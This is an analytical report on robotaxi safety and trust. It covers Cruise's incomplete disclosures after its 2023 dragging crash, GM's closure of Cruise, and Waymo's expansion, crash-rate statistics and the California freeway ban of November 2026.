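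A bad connection doesn't explain why nobody at Cruise told the officials about the car's second movement. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called that movement the "biggest issue candidly". After the DMV meeting, she wrote to a colleague that no regulator had really grasped that the car moved after running the woman over. Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand that an employee at the meeting was relieved that the DMV hadn't asked.

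### The suspension and The Autonocast's response

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on two separate grounds: that the cars were not safe for public operation, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had kept the fleet running the day after the crash, which he called an extremely rare "edge case". In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. The state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, brought its own case. Fortune (2024) reported that at a hearing in February 2024, Judge Robert Mason compared Cruise to Eddie Haskell, a two-faced character in a 1950s television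 comedy.

Autonocast's *Labor On Strike, Automation Under Fire* (2023), from the day before the suspension, covered a new federal investigation of Cruise and a survey that found record-low public confidence in automated cars. According to the show notes for Autonocast's *Cruise In Crisis*, released two days after the suspension, Cruise "hid details" of the crash from the DMV in "another sector-defining incident". In November, Autonocast's *Cybertruck Yuks and Cruise Blues* (2023) discussed the trouble Cruise had caused for the whole industry. The notes are unsigned, so they don't show what Niedermeyer himself thought of Cruise's conduct.

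### Did Cruise hide the dragging?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not meant to mislead regulators, and had intended to play the full video and let officials ask about it. It blamed the outcome on poor leadership, bad judgment, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and faulty video calls. Cruise's other actions that day give this finding some support, because a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video or discussed it with city officials. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, relied on Cruise's own employees and documents, and did not interview the regulators who said they had been misled.

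Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, judged the same evidence more harshly. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, he argued that Cruise had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He thought Quinn Emanuel had documented this in detail but softened its conclusions. He is right about what Cruise told the press, because its leaders knew by the morning of 3 October that their account was incomplete and chose not to correct it.

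Federal authorities also went further than Quinn Emanuel had. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. Quinn Emanuel had traced the first written report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, but Fenrick, who did know, had approved the draft. NHTSA's rules also required reports to describe what happened after a crash as well as the crash itself.

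"Hid details" is therefore a fair description of how Cruise treated reporters and of its first written report to NHTSA. It is less certain that the phrase fits Cruise's dealings with the DMV, the agency named in the show notes. Cruise probably tried to play the whole video for DMV officials, but it left them to discover the worst part for themselves.

Koopman worries that the argument over disclosure has drawn attention away from the car. He agrees that Cruise's culture was at fault and thinks its silence was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its service. But Quinn Emanuel did not examine safety engineering, and Cruise had worked hard to present the crash as one that no robotaxi could have foreseen. Even if its staff had been completely open on the first morning, its cars would still have been running software that could drive off with a person underneath.

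### Trust as a developer's main asset

Niedermeyer had written about the value of openness in 2019, in Lesson 10 of an article for The Drive, where he called trust the "currency" of automated driving. He argued that robotaxis won't compete on handling or performance, so the only thing a developer can sell is passengers' belief that it has done everything it can to keep them safe. He compared this with flying, where people are happy to board either a Boeing or an Airbus.

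Niedermeyer believed that trust comes from a long relationship, in which people come to understand what a company wants and how it operates, and become confident that it will respond to their concerns and won't disappear. He thought developers that seek as little oversight as possible hurt themselves as well as the people who share the road with their cars. He also expected that an automated car would one day kill someone even though its developer had not been obviously reckless, as Uber had been. He thought a developer could prepare for that only by being honest about the risks, so that a crash would not overturn everything people thought they knew about the company.

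He wrote this four years before the Cruise crash, so applying it to Cruise extends his argument rather than reporting his verdict. The crash resembled the one he had imagined, except that the woman survived. A hit-and-run driver had started it, and by Cruise's count its cars had covered more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. If the company had explained the dragging straight away, it could have made a reasonable case for patience. It did not, and a highway patrol official told one of its executives that his colleagues felt "punked". Cruise also resisted oversight. When NHTSA said it would investigate, Cruise's staff prepared talking points that described such investigations as "punitive" and questioned the agency's motives.

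Smith's essay shows a weakness in treating trust as a currency. He objected to saying that Cruise was "rebuilding" trust, because that implied the company had once earned it, and because a company can be trusted without being trustworthy. Good publicity can make a developer popular while its cars remain unsafe. Niedermeyer's lesson avoids this problem only if candour and outside oversight count for more than public confidence, which is easier to measure and manipulate.

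### Why GM closed Cruise

GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited growing competition and the "time and expense" of expanding the service. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it.

Cruise was losing heavily before the crash. It lost $791 million in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the woman was hit, according to Harrison (2024) in *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise*. A year later the quarterly loss had fallen to $435 million, but the service was still suspended and bringing in little revenue. Ford and Volkswagen had also made billion-dollar investments in robotaxis and backed away. Richard Bishop, an industry consultant, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet but that profits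 were "way out there". GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving the robotaxi business, according to Panday (2024) in *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The two federal penalties came to $2 million, too little to have affected GM's decision to leave.

GM had been willing to bear larger losses while Cruise was growing. The suspension closed Cruise's most important market, San Francisco, where it had far more cars than in any other city, according to Understanding AI's *California suspension is an existential threat to Cruise*. Cruise was then delayed by more than a year while Waymo kept expanding. GM's executives kept saying the robotaxis would return, but each month of delay pushed any profit further off. The losses best explain why GM gave up, and the loss of trust helps explain why it did so in 2024. Without the crash, Cruise might have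 had a few more years to show that the business could work, though it would still have needed billions of dollars.

GM moved Cruise's engineers in-house to work on automation for consumer cars, where it already offered Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for highways. In Niedermeyer's terms, GM had gone from a business where the company is responsible for a crash back to one where the customer is.

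## Waymo's driverless expansion

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept adding cities while Cruise was suspended and after GM gave up on it. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that it was running driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas by November 2026. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, put its traffic at more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. That is well short of the more than one million paid rides a week that co-CEO Mawakana promised by the end of the year, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported in February. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), by a former Waymo engineer, describes that target as slipping.

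Waymo measures its experience in rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver or safety driver in the car. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. That month it was adding more than 4 million a week. At that pace, the total would pass 350 million by early December. Tesla's largest claim is 10 million. Waymo plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

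### A slog, even for Waymo

Niedermeyer said in 2024 that Waymo was the only company really operating self-driving cars. In May 2026, an episode of The Autonocast, excerpted by Car Curious, discussed how hard that had turned out to be. It covered empty Waymos that had queued up in a cul-de-sac in Atlanta and flooding in San Antonio, where one Waymo got into trouble. The San Antonio incident led to a software recall of the whole fleet and delayed the company's launch.

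One of the hosts pointed out that neither problem was new, since empty cars had gathered in the same way in San Francisco and Waymo had struggled with standing water in Arizona. He said it was hard to tell why such faults recur in new cities, because there are "blurry areas" between system design and validation on one side and operations on the other, a point he credited to Korosec. He doubted that Tesla could avoid a long, difficult process when Waymo had been through one "with all its experience and sensors and operations".

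The excerpts don't name the speakers, but this remark is probably Niedermeyer's. The speaker addresses Korosec directly, so he is either Niedermeyer or Roy, and his doubts about Tesla sound more like Niedermeyer.

Flooded streets show why it is hard to separate design faults from operational ones. The design is at fault if the car's software can't recognise deep water, which validation should have caught, but operations are at fault if the company knew a storm was coming and left its cars on low-lying roads. A company can also hide a design fault by treating it as an operational one. If it closes the flooded streets to its cars, the incidents stop until the same weakness turns up again in the next city.

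Waymo makes a similar argument about its rivals. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since its 15-year head start is worth most if rivals can't take a shortcut. Tesla's rapid growth in Texas is some evidence that a newcomer can move faster, but its cars haven't yet driven far enough to encounter many of the situations that have troubled Waymo.

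The Autonocast also had some praise for Waymo. In another May episode, also excerpted by Car Curious, one of the hosts described visiting the company's San Francisco depot. He thought its converted Jaguars were awkward to service and had heard a creak from the suspension on one ride, but said otherwise "they're really doing a good job".

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and compares that with its own record. It chooses an outcome that appears in both its own and human crash data, such as a crash in which anyone is reported hurt. It calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Crowded districts have more crashes, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because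 about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It then multiplies the rate by its own mileage.

For crashes with any reported injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles that predicts about 1,023 crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, whoever was at fault, so the difference is 841 crashes, or 82 percent. The same calculation for each area gives these figures:

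| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,023 | 182 |

(Rounding makes the columns differ slightly from the totals.)

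San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes because its estimated human crash rate is over three times that of Phoenix, so a large error in that estimate would distort the headline figure. Excluding the Bay Area still leaves a reduction of 73 percent. Keeping the Bay Area but dropping the allowance for unreported crashes leaves about three-quarters, and making both changes leaves around 60 percent.

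Nearly half of the improvement comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures don't show how often another driver rear-ended one of its cars.

Waymo's researchers developed the method, but they published it in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can repeat the calculation using crash reports that federal rules require. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute, said the consistency of the results across cities supported the conclusions. Waymo claims more in its publicity than its data support. In September it called the evidence "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury, although that number is an estimate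 of crashes that didn't happen.

### The dispute over the numbers

The transport writer David Zipper has questioned whether the record yet shows that robotaxis are safer than people, and a reply in The Argument, an online magazine, defended the data. The answer depends largely on which outcome is measured, and the doubters are right about deaths. At the national rate of about one death every 80 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only three or four over Waymo's distance, so a count of one or two for Waymo would be weak evidence that its cars are safer. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

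The evidence is much stronger for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, and Waymo had about three. Chance strongly affects a count this small, but a standard 95 percent interval puts the underlying figure at no more than nine, still 85 percent below the human figure.

Waymo's advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Professional drivers would be a sensible comparison, because a robotaxi often replaces one of them and the general population includes people who are drunk or have just learned to drive. Waymo's advantage over taxi and ride-hail drivers could be smaller than its advantage over drivers in general, but the company says nobody publishes the data needed for a full comparison.

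Koopman has raised two further objections. The first is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so a lifetime average mixes the current system with versions it no longer uses. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its last two data updates allow a rough check. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at the end of March and again at the end of June, after about 50 million more miles. If the newer software had been much worse, that figure would have fallen by several points, but a fault introduced last month would not show up.

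His second objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes crash with nobody inside, which makes an injury less likely. That must improve Waymo's injury figures a little. But the injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down 82 percent, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

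A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90 percent compared with people driving newer cars, which suggests that modern safety equipment accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

### Faults that crash data miss

In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman is more concerned with incidents in which nobody is hurt. He expects each tenfold increase in a fleet to turn more rare situations into regular problems. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a situation that arises once in a million miles should come up about four times a week.

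One of his examples is a grass fire that closed a road near San Francisco. A Waymo with a passenger aboard couldn't handle the closure, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman thinks the company should have foreseen this, since grass fires are common in California and a safety standard for automated vehicles has mentioned wildfires since 2020. He also lists robotaxis that blocked fire engines, honked at one another in a car park at night and drove past a stopped school bus. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because children may be crossing, but the car usually hits nobody, so the incident doesn't appear in injury figures.

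The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed another weakness when it immobilised Waymo's cars. In the May episode of The Autonocast, a host recalled reports of first responders having to climb into Waymos and drive them. Remote assistance can guide one stuck car while the rest of the fleet carries on, but a power cut leaves many cars needing help at once, when police and firefighters are also at their busiest.

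A reader who commented on Koopman's essay fairly objected that Koopman counted every disruption by a robotaxi but treated the human drivers it replaces as if they caused none. People also block streets and ignore school buses, and some ride-hail drivers assault their passengers. There are no comparable rates for most of this behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether Waymo makes a city's streets more or less orderly. But unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share software, so when one makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it.

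California police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but Car Curious' excerpts suggest that the notice carries no fine. The company has to pass it to the California DMV, within about 72 hours as one host remembered it. Supporters say that operators of large fleets just budget for fines, whereas a record of repeated violations gives the DMV grounds to act. Koopman objects that letting companies off was tolerable with ten cars but isn't with thousands.

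### The freeway ban

In November 2026, the DMV did act on a repeated fault. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

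The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, effective 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Popa reported that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active work zones despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

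Waymo said that the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway rides. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also stopped freeway rides outside California to "evaluate our performance". Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

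Waymo therefore went further than the order required, whereas Cruise had kept its fleet running the day after its crash. But the public learned of the ban only when the San Francisco Business Times reported it on 17 November, six days after it took effect. By the standard of openness that Niedermeyer set out in 2019, Waymo should have announced the ban first.

### Has Waymo validated its service?

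Before Waymo runs new software in cars without a driver, it tests the software against a set of acceptance criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Comparing the cars' crash record after release with that of human drivers shows whether this assessment was right.

On surface streets in the five areas with published data, an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, and none of the objections comes close to overturning it. The evidence is thinner for the ten or so newer cities, which have no published comparison yet. Atlanta's reduction was similar to that in older markets, which is encouraging, but none of the five areas gets much snow.

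The safety page leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and a car that enters a work zone without hitting anything would not appear in the injury figures anyway. Waymo approved freeway driving through its process in 2025, and the cars drove into work zones. It then approved a corrected version, and the same thing happened again. The second failure is more damaging because Waymo had made the correction specifically to solve this problem. Roadworks are also routine on freeways. People drive into work zones too, and Waymo's cars may still prove safer than human drivers on freeways overall, but Waymo has not yet shown that they are.

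Outsiders can check Waymo's crash record more easily than its tests. The company has published its acceptance criteria, but Koopman complains that the public mostly has to take Waymo's word when it says it has fixed a fault. In 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to prevent the release of safety information that it regarded as a trade secret. Autonocast's *Cruise Goes Live, Trust vs Trade Secrets* discussed what the suit meant for the industry's attempts to win public trust. Waymo has since become much more open about crashes, and David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has urged other developers to follow its example. The DMV will now use evidence supplied by Waymo to decide whether the cars can return to California's freeways. If Waymo claims secrecy for that evidence too, the public will have to rely on the DMV's judgment.
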